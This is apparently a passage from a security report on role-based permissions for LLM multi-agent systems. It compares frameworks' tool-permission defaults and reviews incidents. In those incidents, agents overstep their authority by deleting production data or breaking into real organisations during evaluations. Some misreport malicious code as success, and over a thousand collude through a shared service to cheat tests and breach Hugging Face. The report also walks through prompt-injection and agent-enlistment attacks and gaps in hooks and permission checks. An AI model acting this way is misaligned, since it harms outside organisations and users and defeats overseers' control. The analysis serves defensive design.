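Some of the newest work uses JaCaMo itself. EMAS's *Programme*, for a May 2026 workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, includes a JaCaMo system by Üstgel and colleagues in which specialised agents use LLMs to write software tests. The system met its code coverage target on all seven benchmarks. Ciortea and Cranefield presented a JaCaMo prototype for home heating in which an LLM evaluates an agent's explanation of a mistake and rewrites the agent's skills. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent learned in 90% of cases to check and close a window before heating the room. When a person had left the window open so that a bird could fly out, corrective learning led the agent to respect that wish in only 40% of cases.

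These results show that JaCaMo can run useful LLM-based systems, but neither abstract describes using the organisation to restrict tools. The heating prototype also illustrates why tool restrictions should be kept outside the agent's skills. If feedback can rewrite a skill, it can also rewrite any limit that exists only in that skill.

At the same workshop, Malomgré and Simoens proposed separating the component that suggests actions from the layer that enforces a risk policy on them. Another group of agents audits and updates the model that supplies the safety assessments. Their design places the check outside the decision-maker, as the grant rule requires, but the policy concerns risk rather than an agent's position in a team.

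In *A Hybrid Role-Based Reference Architecture for LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Systems*, Aşıcı and Gürcan (2026) make roles part of the running program. Developers declare each role and its actions in Java, and the software validates the declarations as it runs. They demonstrate the architecture with a hotel reservation system and aim to make LLM systems easier to maintain and extend. Declared actions would be a convenient place to attach permissions, though a valid declaration does not by itself show that a particular call is authorised.

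Gürcan also defends the persona as a starting point in *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026), written with Challenger. They argue that a label such as "caregiver" gives an LLM too little guidance, so developers should describe the role's values, responsibilities and boundaries in a structured persona. They accept that a persona also needs norms, memory and institutional roles. A persona's boundaries are still only prompt text, which cannot by itself block a tool call.

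*LAMAS* (Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues, August 2026) comes closest to placing LLM agents in a full symbolic organisation. It builds on an organisational model called Sonar rather than on MOISE. Each position has a position agent, which holds its permissions and obligations. A separate member agent does the work and may be an LLM agent, a conventional program or a person. The organisation can replace a member without changing the position.

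This division would suit least privilege well if every tool call had to go through the position agent. The LLM would then act through a symbolic agent that encodes its rights, much as an agent in an electronic institution acts through a governor. Dellen and colleagues describe the organisation as a corridor of permissible actions that prevents forbidden ones. But they leave out the details of how position agents hold members to their roles, and their simulator includes a parameter for how eagerly members follow the constraints. Such constraints are closer to norms with sanctions than to a block on forbidden actions. The paper presents an architecture and reports no experiments.

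Lamas is also meant to reorganise itself while it runs. Its agents can use special protocols to change the organisation's rules, roles and lines of communication, and the project plans to use reinforcement learning to choose these changes. This could keep a team effective when its work changes, but it also lets the agents change the permissions that restrict them. If the software team used such a system, its agents might learn that releases go faster when the coder can deploy, and add *deploy_production* to the coder's position. To prevent that, the owner would have to keep the grants outside the part of the organisation that the agents can change.

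## What do current orchestration frameworks attach to a role?

In the orchestration frameworks in use in late 2026, a developer gives each agent a job description, which goes into the prompt, and usually a list of tools, which ordinary code reads. Nothing connects the description to the list. Under the grant rule for MOISE, by contrast, an agent would get a tool by taking on a goal and lose the tool once the goal was achieved.

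Agent frameworks first used roles as job descriptions. MetaGPT and ChatDev, two research systems from 2023, staffed an imaginary software company with LLM agents prompted to act as a product manager, a programmer or a tester. The prompts were meant to divide up the work, not to control access. Microsoft developed AutoGen in the same period and has since merged it with another of its toolkits. Bansal (2025), in *Microsoft Agent Framework*, reported on the public preview of the combined product in October 2025.

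### Is the role only text?

CrewAI stays closest to the early systems. According to *Agents*, a guide to CrewAI 1.15.11, every agent must have a role, a goal and a backstory, all written as text. One sample agent is a "Senior Data Scientist" with over 10 years of experience. Tools are a separate, optional setting. If the online shop gave its refund agent the backstory of a clerk who never pays out more than £50, the limit would be in the text given to the model, but no code would enforce it.

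In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a main agent can delegate work to subagents. A developer defines a subagent in a text file, which requires only a name and a description that the main agent uses to decide when to delegate. The rest of the file contains the subagent's prompt and optional settings for its tools and permissions. Anthropic's documentation covers versions up to 2.1.314, and its Agent SDK offers the same features to developers building their own applications.

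The OpenAI Agents SDK has no separate field for a role. OpenAI's *Agent definitions* describes an agent as a package of a model, instructions, tools, checks and links to other agents. OpenAI advises developers to split an agent in two when part of the work needs different tools or a different approval policy. This is much closer to how a security officer would define a role than writing a backstory is. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* warns that splitting too early creates more prompts and more places that need approval, without necessarily improving the result.

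Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) likewise combines instructions with a tool list. LangGraph, from LangChain, has no built-in roles. A developer defines the work as a graph. Each node is a function or an agent, and the edges determine which node runs next.

### What an agent gets by default

A CrewAI agent has no tools unless the developer lists them, and it cannot delegate to other agents unless the developer turns delegation on. Both defaults are fail-safe. In OpenAI's and Microsoft's examples, an agent also has only the tools in its definition.

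Claude Code has the opposite default. A subagent with no tool list inherits nearly all the main agent's tools, including those from external servers connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The developer can restrict this with a list of allowed tools, a list of denied tools or both. A tool on both lists is denied.

This default makes some mistakes hard to notice. Claude Code ignores any setting it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so if a developer types "tool" instead of "tools", a reviewer that should have had three tools gets the full set. Since version 2.1.296, the misspelled setting appears in a debug log. A list that contains only misspelled tool names is easier to catch, because Claude Code usually refuses to start the subagent.

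A subagent can also gain tools from a setting that seems unrelated to access. Anthropic explains that a subagent with persistent memory automatically gets the tools for reading, writing and editing files, even if its tool list omits them. Turning on memory so that a read-only reviewer can remember past reviews would therefore also let it write and edit files.

However, a subagent may inherit a tool without having free use of it, because Claude Code checks each of the subagent's calls against the permission rules of the whole session.

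### Hidden tools and refused calls

A framework can restrict a tool by leaving it out of the list it sends to the model, or by offering the tool and refusing particular calls. Claude Code's tool lists take the first approach. Anthropic says an unlisted tool "isn't in the subagent's session at all", so the subagent works without it and triggers no error or permission request.

This is real protection, since the limit doesn't depend on the model following instructions. But when a tool is hidden, there is no record of out-of-scope calls like those Malik and colleagues saw. The owner would want to know if the coder on the software team suddenly tried to deploy to production, because that may be the first sign of an injected instruction.

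A tool list is also too coarse for most of the software team's grants, which depended on arguments such as the branch name. Suppose the owner wants the coder subagent to run shell commands but not *git push*, which sends code to a shared repository. If the owner puts *git push* on the coder's list of denied tools, Claude Code removes the whole shell tool. The owner can block only that command with a rule in the session's settings, but the rule applies to the main agent and every subagent.

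A tool list that includes the shell can also be less strict than it looks. Anthropic says that an example subagent with tools for reading, searching and running shell commands cannot write files. But shell commands can write files, so the restriction depends on the session's permission rules.

Anthropic stresses that Claude Code enforces those rules and that the model does not, so a prompt cannot change them. For the Agent SDK, Anthropic sets out the check in six steps:

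1. Hooks run. These are the developer's own programs, and any of them can refuse the call.
2. A matching deny rule refuses the call, even if a hook has approved it.
3. A matching ask rule sends the call to the application for a decision.
4. The session's permission mode may settle the matter. One mode approves file edits, for example, and another approves almost everything.
5. A matching allow rule approves the call.
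6. The application's own function decides whatever is left.

This is the kind of mediation point that JaCaMo lacks for ordinary artifacts. It sits outside the model, receives the tool and its arguments, and acts before the call runs. In the default mode, a call that needs approval fails unless something approves it. Reading files in the working folder and running harmless shell commands need no approval.

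The *allowed_tools* setting is easy to misread because it approves the listed tools in advance but does not forbid the rest. If a developer lists only the reading tool and also chooses the mode that skips permission checks, the agent can still edit files and run shell commands. Another mode, *auto*, leaves many permission decisions to a classifier model. Code still enforces the refusals, but the classifier could make the same kinds of mistakes as other models.

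Hooks are the best place for limits on a single role, because a hook in a subagent's file runs only while that subagent is active. In Anthropic's example, a database subagent may run shell commands, and a short script checks each one and blocks any that would change data. But if the developer forgets to make the script executable on a Mac or Linux machine, the hook fails and the command runs anyway. If nobody has marked the project's folder as trusted, Claude Code starts the subagent but skips the hooks in its file. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles suggest that both mistakes should stop the work instead.

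OpenAI's equivalent is the guardrail, a check on an agent's input, its output or a tool call. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain. In the shop, a guardrail on the refund agent's input would therefore not run when the mail agent handed over a claim. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the effect, which also follows from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. For security testing, developers have to write this check themselves, and OpenAI says it should compare the target, action, arguments, caller's identity and time window with the approved scope.

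OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks can also pause a tool call until a person approves it. Microsoft's documentation uses a refund as its example. The sample program prints the tool's name and the order number, then asks for a yes or no, which doesn't give an employee enough information to judge the claim. The program also collects the customer's replies at the same console, so a shop that copied it carelessly could end up asking customers to approve their own refunds.

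In ADK, a developer can attach a callback that runs before a tool and can replace the call with a refusal. In LangGraph, developers write such checks into the graph's code, which can also pause for human input.

### Shared programs and shared keys

Agents in these frameworks commonly run inside one program. The developer can give them different tools, but separating their credentials takes extra work, and one agent can end up with permissions meant for another.

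In Claude Code, subagents belong to their parent's session. A subagent that refers to an MCP server already configured there shares the parent's connection. When the user grants a background subagent's permission request for the rest of the session, the grant covers the whole session, including the main agent. If a user lets the coder run a deployment script this way, any other agent with a shell tool could run it too.

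The OpenAI SDK lets a developer put the user's identity and a database connection into a run's context, which tools can read but the model cannot. An injected instruction therefore can't make the model reveal keys stored there, and tools can reliably identify whose request they are handling. But all agents in a run share the same context, so if it holds a database connection with full rights, a tool written for the mail agent could use all of those rights.

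Code execution weakens these divisions further. Anthropic notes that a rule against writing to a secrets folder blocks Claude's file tools and recognised shell commands, but not a script that opens the files itself. Its solution is a sandbox that the operating system enforces. CrewAI has removed its own code-running tool and directs developers to dedicated sandbox services.

### What passes between agents

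The frameworks differ in how much text they pass along when one agent hands work to another. This matters because text written by a stranger can reach an agent with more permissions this way.

OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes the transfer as a tool call. If the mail agent can hand over to the refund agent, it has a tool named *transfer_to_refund_agent*. By default, the refund agent then sees the entire conversation, including the customer's email. A developer can add a filter that removes part of the history. OpenAI supplies one that removes earlier tool calls but would leave the email in place.

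Microsoft's framework lets every agent in a handoff workflow hand over to every other, unless the developer restricts this. Microsoft's *A Tour of the Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) describes the result as a graph of agents with directed edges, from which the framework generates the handoff tools. Its example is a shop much like the one in this report. The triage agent talks to customers and has no refund tool. A stricter version removes the edge from triage to refunds, so only the returns agent can pass a customer to refunds.

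Those edges resemble MOISE's communication links, and here code enforces them, but they don't stop agents from seeing each other's messages. According to Microsoft's *Design agent handoff message schemas*, the framework broadcasts the conversation to all participants after each turn, leaving out the content of tool calls. A hidden instruction in a customer's message would therefore reach the refund agent before any agent had handed it the case. Triage can also still reach refunds through the returns agent. An attacker now has to mislead two agents, but a single message may be enough to mislead both.

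Claude Code passes much less. An ordinary subagent starts with an empty conversation, its own prompt, a task written by the main agent and the project's standing instructions. It returns only its final report. Claude Code adds a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval in the report carry no authority from the user, and it flags some text that imitates system messages. The header is only text, but code enforces a further rule that no message from another agent counts as approval of a pending call. This arrangement is close to the policy proposed for the software team, in which requests carry information but no rights.

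A fork, by contrast, is a subagent that copies its parent's whole conversation and exact set of tools, so it also receives any hostile text the parent has read.

None of these frameworks automatically limits an agent to the rights it shares with whoever asked for the work. A triage agent with no tools can hand over to an agent that pays refunds. A Claude Code subagent can have access that its parent lacks, because its file can connect it to MCP servers that the main agent can't use. Anthropic suggests this partly to keep long tool descriptions out of the main conversation. But the main agent can still ask the subagent to use those tools, which could make the subagent a confused deputy. For subagents from plugins, Claude Code ignores settings for MCP servers, hooks and permission modes.

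Subagents inherit the main session's permission mode. If the main session is in planning mode, which restricts changes to files, its subagents stay in that mode too, so delegating work can't bypass the review of the plan. But if the main session skips permission checks, its subagents also skip them, even if their own files specify a stricter mode.

The restriction on which agents may start which others is also weaker below the top level. In Claude Code, a developer can use a list to limit a main agent to starting two named types of subagent. Claude Code ignores the same list in a subagent's file, so the subagent can start any type that the session's rules allow. By default, subagents can nest three layers deep.

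### Rights that follow the work

Several frameworks let access change during a job. In the OpenAI SDK, a handoff can depend on a function that runs while the agents are working. The shop could use it to keep the refund agent out of reach until the order records contain a match:

```python
def claim_matches(ctx, agent):
    return orders.has_match(ctx.context.claim_id)

mail_agent = Agent(
    name="Mail agent",
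    handoffs=[handoff(refund_agent, is_enabled=claim_matches)],
)
```

This serves the same purpose as a sequence in a MOISE scheme, and it relies on the order records instead of an agent's report. But it controls only the handoff. Once the refund agent has the conversation, its tool will accept any order number unless a guardrail compares that number with the claim.

Claude Code's planning mode separates a reading stage from an editing stage, and an application can switch modes during a session. Anthropic says that when an owner withdraws a right by changing a permission rule, the change applies from the next tool call. In RBAC-MAS, an agent could keep working under a copy of the old policy.

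CrewAI lets a program change an agent's tools after the agent has been created, and a CrewAI task can have its own tool list. That task list is the closest these frameworks come to attaching a grant to a goal. LangGraph controls order most strictly, because a node for refunds runs only when the graph's edges lead to it. ADK can also run agents in a fixed sequence.

In each case the developer has to decide what counts as a stage and write the code for it. The frameworks supply switches but no shared record of which goals are open, who has committed to them and which roles may commit to them.

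These frameworks also have no obligations in MOISE's sense. A CrewAI task names an agent and an expected result, but the agent works on it because the program runs the task, and there is no norm for it to violate. The frameworks have less need for obligations than JaCaMo, whose agents can decline work, because a LangGraph program can simply run the reviewer after the coder. But they lack a response when work isn't done. If nobody answers an approval request, the run stays paused, and no other role acquires a duty to deal with it.

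### Access roles on an enterprise platform

Some business platforms already have roles that carry access rights, and they have extended these to agents. One is ServiceNow, whose software runs IT support and other internal services for companies. ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control*, updated in March 2026, describes access control lists that determine who may start an agent and what data the agent can then reach. Agents are subject to the same lists as human users.

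An agent can inherit roles from the user who starts it. Role masking limits this inheritance to an allow-list that an administrator writes:

agent's roles = roles of the user ∩ roles on the allow-list

Suppose the shop uses such a platform and a support manager can read orders, issue refunds and edit the catalogue. The complaint agent's allow-list contains the roles for reading orders and issuing refunds. When the manager starts the agent, it gets those two roles and cannot edit the catalogue. When a trainee who can only read orders starts the same agent, it can only read orders.

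The administrator sets this list of roles in advance, so an injected instruction can't lead the agent to activate a powerful role outside it, whereas in ordinary RBAC it could. The limits also apply to the platform's data rather than to the tools in the agent's program, so changing the agent's prompt or giving it another tool wouldn't widen its access.

Masking by itself doesn't adjust an agent's roles to each stage of a job. The manager's complaint agent has the refund role even while it is reading the customer's message, when it only needs to read. Masking also doesn't distinguish a justified refund from an unjustified one, since both use the same role. ServiceNow provides a manual test to confirm that only the intended people can start an agent. The test is worth doing, but it covers users' access, not what a deceived agent could do with the roles it inherits.

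### Agents as employees

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) take the company metaphor further in the research system they present in *From Skills to Talent*. They complain that current frameworks specify roles through descriptive prompts "rather than executable contracts", so agents claim abilities they don't have. This is fair of CrewAI's role field but overlooks CrewAI's tool list, which is executable.

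The OneManCompany system has one human, the chief executive. Every other employee consists of a "talent" (a package of prompts, skills and tools) and a "container" (the program that runs it). If a project needs a skill that nobody has, an HR agent searches a market of talents and presents a shortlist. The chief executive approves a candidate, and the software then sets up the new employee's tools and place in the hierarchy.

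In this design, each employee comes with its own access. Employees and the platform interact only through six defined interfaces. Yu and colleagues say that no container can bypass the company's policies on validating tasks, passing on events or using memory, but they don't include tool calls in that list. In their main algorithm, one check runs before the platform hands over a task, and another runs after the employee has carried out the whole task with its tools. A coder could therefore deploy its branch between the two checks, unless the program in its container stopped it.

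Unlike MOISE, the market lets members of the public contribute talents, each with its own tool settings. Those settings reflect what the contributor thought the employee would need, which may be more than a particular project needs. Under least privilege, the company would have to start from its own list of tools and remove any tool not on it.

OneManCompany completed 84.67% of the tasks in PRDBench, a benchmark of software projects, 15.48 percentage points above the previous best result. This is good evidence that an organisational layer can help agents finish work, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether they stay within their permissions.

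### Protocols between agents and services

Two open protocols handle part of authorisation when tools or agents run on somebody else's servers. MCP connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different developers exchange tasks. MCP's 2025 specifications base authorisation over the web on OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving one program limited access to another, but leave its use optional. A server must accept only tokens issued for it and may not pass them on to another service, which prevents one form of the confused deputy problem. In A2A, an agent publishes a card that lists the ways a caller can prove its identity, and the receiving agent applies its own policy to each request. The application must still determine which role a caller has in a team, whether its goal is open and whether order 1182 deserves a refund, because neither protocol does so. In Claude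 Code, an MCP server can label a tool as needing a person's involvement, and no allow rule can override that label.

### The frameworks beside JaCaMo

| Framework | Tools if none are listed | Main controls on a tool call | What the next agent receives | Order of work and duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | None | Tool list of the agent or task | Results of earlier tasks | Tasks assigned to agents; no duties |
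| LangGraph | None | Code in the graph; pauses for a person | Whatever shared state the developer defines | Edges fix the order; no duties |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | None | Tool list; human approval | All user and agent messages | Permitted handoffs; no duties |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | None | Tool list; tool guardrails; human approval | The whole conversation, unless filtered | Handoffs that code can switch on and off; no duties |
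| Claude Code and Agent SDK | Nearly all the parent's tools | Tool list; hooks; permission rules; human approval | A written task, or everything in a fork | Planning mode and changeable rules; no duties |
| Google ADK | None | Tool list; callbacks before a call | The session's history and state | Fixed sequences; no duties |
| JaCaMo | Not applicable; agents use the artifacts in their workspace | Norms on organisational operations only; ordinary artifacts need their own checks | Messages that the agents choose to send | Schemes fix the order; norms create duties |

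The LLM frameworks can stop an action, and most can also check its arguments or ask a person before it runs. JaCaMo's organisation can't do this for actions such as a refund or a deployment. But it provides several things the newer frameworks leave to each developer: a limit on how many agents hold a role, a default rule against combining roles, a record of which agents are committed to which goals, and a duty for someone to act when a deadline passes.

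Before a tool call, a Claude Code hook, an OpenAI tool guardrail or an ADK callback could look up the agent's mission in a MOISE organisation and apply the grant rule. The program, not the model, would have to supply the agent's identity and the number of the issue or claim. It would also have to refuse the call whenever the organisation's records were unavailable. With a Claude Code hook, the developer would have to write that refusal explicitly, because a hook that fails to run lets the call continue.

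## How have LLM agents exceeded their authority, and would role models have stopped them?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and AI companies documented several cases in which LLM agents exceeded their authority, or in which a flaw would have let them. Some agents did so only in a researcher's test, while others deleted a customer's data or broke into the servers of companies unrelated to their task. Seven of these cases are a harder test of role models than the shop or the software team, because nobody invented these cases to suit MOISE.

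Four mechanisms could have made a difference: communication links, mission permissions, role incompatibility and the adapted version's goal-dependent grants. As implemented, MOISE would have stopped none of the seven cases, because it checks only the organisation's own records, and the harm always came through something else, such as a database, a code-running tool or a network connection. The adapted version would be more likely to stop them if software outside the model checked every tool call and every message between agents. Nobody has rerun the cases under either version, so these conclusions are inferred from the rules.

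### Agents that could enlist more powerful agents

Now Assist is ServiceNow's set of AI agents for IT support and other office work. The security company AppOmni found that instructions hidden in a support ticket could lead a harmless agent to enlist a more powerful one (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Aaron Costello of AppOmni tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One summarises and categorises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update many kinds of record. He created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's. When an administrator set the ticket agent to work on that user's ticket, the agents copied the contents of a restricted ticket into it, where the user could read them, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on. In further tests, an agent gave a malicious user the administrator role, and agents emailed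 records out of the system.

The agents had too much authority in two ways. By default, ServiceNow put all the agents on a channel, such as its chat assistant, into one team, where any agent could discover and enlist any other. The agents also acted with the rights of the person who had started them, here an administrator, even while following text that somebody else had written. Customers can restrict who may discover or start an agent, according to the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue. This wouldn't have helped, because the administrator was entitled to use both agents.

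ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni has a reason to stress the danger because it sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. The AI Agent Index classes the finding as research on a risk, not as an incident.

AppOmni advises customers to make privileged tools wait for a person's approval and to divide their agents into teams by task. Putting the ticket agent and the records agent in separate teams stops the first from reaching the second, just as removing a communication link would. But a company may need that link, for example to let the records agent save a ticket's category, and a harmful request could then pass through it too.

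A goal-dependent grant would have blocked the harmful request. While the goal was to categorise one ticket, the grant would have covered only reading that ticket and setting its category, so neither agent could have opened a different one. Role masking could have withheld the administrator role from both agents, though the records agent would still have needed access to tickets. Mission permissions would have helped only if the ticket agent had no right to start a scheme, since otherwise it could have obliged the records agent to act. Role incompatibility is irrelevant here because the two agents already had separate roles.

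A similar flaw, involving the agents that helped maintain the public repository for Google's ADK, came to light on 3 August 2026. Lisichkin (2026), whose employer Pillar Security found the flaw, describes it in *I'll Just Call You* as the first practical case in a production system in which an attacker could use one agent against another.

Cyber Security News' *A Malicious GitHub Issue Could Turn Google’s AI Agent Against Its Own* (2026) explains that the repository had two tiers of agents. A low-privileged agent responded whenever anyone reported an issue or proposed a change to the code. Google reserved a high-privileged agent for trusted maintainers. The security company Aviatrix traces the flaw to an account named adk-bot, which passed the high-privileged agent's authorisation check. A stranger's issue could lead the low-privileged agent to start the high-privileged one, and the check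 would allow it.

An attacker could have obtained credentials, run code and tampered with proposed changes. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) says Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws after Pillar demonstrated them.

A specification with no communication link between the two agents would have ruled out this request, but only if the checking software could identify the sender. MOISE's 2005 middleware could not verify senders, so a shared account would have defeated its check too. The adapted version gives each agent its own credential, so the link check would work, as would a grant that opened the goal "fix the code" only when a maintainer started a scheme.

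This case is unusual because role incompatibility might also have helped. One account in effect held two positions, one that dealt with the public and one that could order changes to the code. MOISE treats two roles as incompatible unless the designer declares otherwise, so even the existing software would have blocked the account from holding both roles in one group. The repository's own check, however, would not have taken account of that restriction, and the developers would still have had to notice that they were asking one account to do both jobs.

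None of this covers a maintainer who, in good faith, asks an agent to fix an issue that contains a hidden instruction. The request is permitted, the goal is open and the right agent is doing the work. A grant could confine the agent to one branch, but someone would have to read the fix to see that it was harmful.

### Orchestrators that trust a false report

The ServiceNow and Google flaws came from how particular companies had set up their agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, changing the default settings as little as possible. In AutoGen's default team, an orchestrator chooses which agent acts next, and other agents read files, browse the web, write code and run it. The user asks the team to open a file or web page without knowing that it contains hostile text.

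An orchestrator decides what to do next partly from its agents' status reports, such as a message that a file would not open. Triedman and colleagues found that hostile text could pass for such a report. An agent read the text and relayed it, the orchestrator trusted that agent, and the team ran the attacker's code. The researchers identify this as Hardy's confused deputy problem. The user had only asked the team to read something, so the team did not need the authority to run code.

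The attack succeeded in an average of 45% to 64% of runs with hostile web pages, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. Known prompt injections from earlier research succeeded in at most 1%. These averages should be treated with some caution, because one AutoGen team's reported average is 58% even though the attack succeeded in at least 60% of runs with every model. On CrewAI, the attack also made teams send a user's personal data to the attacker in 3% to 65% of runs. All the tests took place in a lab, not on live services.

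The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of each, all long out of date. Current models may be harder to deceive, but some agents in these teams recognised the danger and this didn't protect the team. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote it, adding a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent marked the code as malicious in its comments but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered that the code be run.

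Communication links would not have stopped these attacks, because the orchestrator has to be able to reach the agent that runs code for the team to do any programming. A fixed order of work would not have been enough either. In the AutoGen team with the odd average, the agents took turns in a set order, and the team was as vulnerable as those with an orchestrator. Every agent got its turn with all its tools, whether or not the task needed them, and a MOISE scheme without grants would have the same weakness.

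With grants, the goal "describe this file" would allow the team only to read the file, and the checking software would refuse to run any code. But somebody has to write the scheme, and these orchestrators change their plans as they go. Triedman and colleagues point out that much of the value of such teams comes from this flexibility. If an orchestrator can start a programming scheme after reading the hostile file, the team gets permission to run code and the attack succeeds. The protection depends on fixing the plan before any agent reads untrusted material, or on having a person approve changes to it. It also doesn't protect a user who wants the team to download a program and run it.

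### A right over one agent that reached all of them

Dialogflow CX is Google's platform for building chatbots and voice assistants, such as those that answer a bank's customers. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the security company Varonis, disclosed a flaw in the platform on 7 July 2026. Varonis had reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google released a first security update in April 2026 and finished fixing the flaw in June.

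The platform lets developers add their own Python code to an agent. Google ran this code for all such agents in a project in one shared environment, which code from any agent could alter. A developer with the right to edit one agent could therefore take control of the others. Varonis showed in its own project that an attacker could read customers' conversations and make an agent ask customers for their passwords. The owner would have found the change very hard to notice because Google's logs did not record it.

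To use the flaw, an attacker already needed permission to edit an agent (The Hacker News, 2026), which suggests a malicious employee or someone with a stolen developer account. Varonis knows of no attack that used the flaw before the repair.

None of the four mechanisms would have helped. The chatbots didn't send each other requests, take on each other's work or combine roles. A project could have given each chatbot a separate role and still been vulnerable. The grant rule would not have applied, because the harmful code changed the environment directly and made no tool call for the rule to check. The overly broad right belonged to a person, who could legitimately edit that one agent.

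Role models rest on the assumption that one agent's code can't rewrite another's, or the software that checks them both. The remedy is to isolate the place where the code runs, as with the software team's *run_tests*.

### A coding agent with access to live data

The three remaining cases involved no outside attacker. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways in which agents escalate their privileges, and assumes they do so only when hostile input prompts them. An agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and hosts applications, exceeded its authority without any such input.

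In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted live data from his production database. He described the loss on X. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduces. He called the deletion "unacceptable", said it should never have been possible and promised Lemkin a refund. Replit began to separate each customer's development database, which the agent uses while building, from the production database. It also improved its system for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr reports that Masad announced the changes within 72 hours. It also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may be why its advice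 was wrong.

The agent worked alone, so communication links and role incompatibility don't apply. It had permission for the work because Lemkin had asked it to build the application. A mission doesn't restrict how an agent does the work, so deleting the data would not have broken a norm.

A grant can only distinguish between resources that are already separate. A goal-dependent grant could therefore have limited changes to the development database only if that database was separate from the live one, and Replit introduced automatic separation after the deletion. Once the databases were separate, Replit could withhold access to the live one without using roles or goals.

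Goals would also have helped enforce a "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change the code. Masad's post acknowledged complaints about the freeze. A freeze that exists only as an instruction in the conversation is a prohibition in a prompt. In the adapted version, the owner could close every building goal during a freeze, and the agent would lose its right to make changes until somebody reopened one. This would work even with a single database.

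Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. It also states that publishing an application applies structural changes from the development database to the production one. If the agent has deleted a table during development, a user who is authorised to publish could therefore delete the production table too by publishing. A careful grant of permissions would require separate approval for deleting a table.

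### Test environments that did not contain the models

The two cases in which agents reached the most outside systems began in tests of models' hacking ability. AI companies run these tests before they release a model. Because they switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's ability accurately, the boundary around the test is especially important.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine at a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. The environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured and gave the models internet access, although their prompts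 said they had none.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used what it obtained to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model compromised another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

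Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began reviewing the transcripts and notified the organisations affected. It later added monitoring, tightened its test environments and set new requirements for outside partners. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. It still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

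MOISE's mission permissions have the same gap as these exercises. The models had permission for the goal, finding the flag, but none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. A grant could have listed the permitted addresses, but checking the models' commands would not have reliably enforced it. The models ran programs of their own, one of which scanned about 9,000 targets, and the command that starts a program doesn't reliably show every address the program will contact. The check would have to be on the network, where Anthropic mistakenly believed it already had a barrier. A designer who shared that belief would have had no reason to write a rule about the internet, so the role model would not have made up for the missing barrier.

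Telling a model its limits has some effect. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. By contrast, Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated exercise based on its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, against about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An unenforced written norm can therefore lower the risk, by an amount that depends on the model, but an owner who needs certainty has to block the action.

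In a related case at the UK AI Security Institute, agents had internet access by design, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public project and a campaign to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the code. Bhushan concludes that the agents could do more than their intended authority covered. Grants are designed to close that gap. For example, an agent that needs the internet to look things up could be allowed to read pages but not to submit code or write to people.

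### Agents that built their own organisation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models broke through a barrier in their environment during training and testing between May and July 2026. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They shared one service for installing software packages, and in May they began using it to leave each other messages. They also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet.

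In July, agents that could not solve their test tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

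OpenAI had an early warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed message board activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI began to shut the tests down, and it disclosed its part in the breach two days later. It has since quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and built stronger isolation. It also requires that its more capable models' reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or testing.

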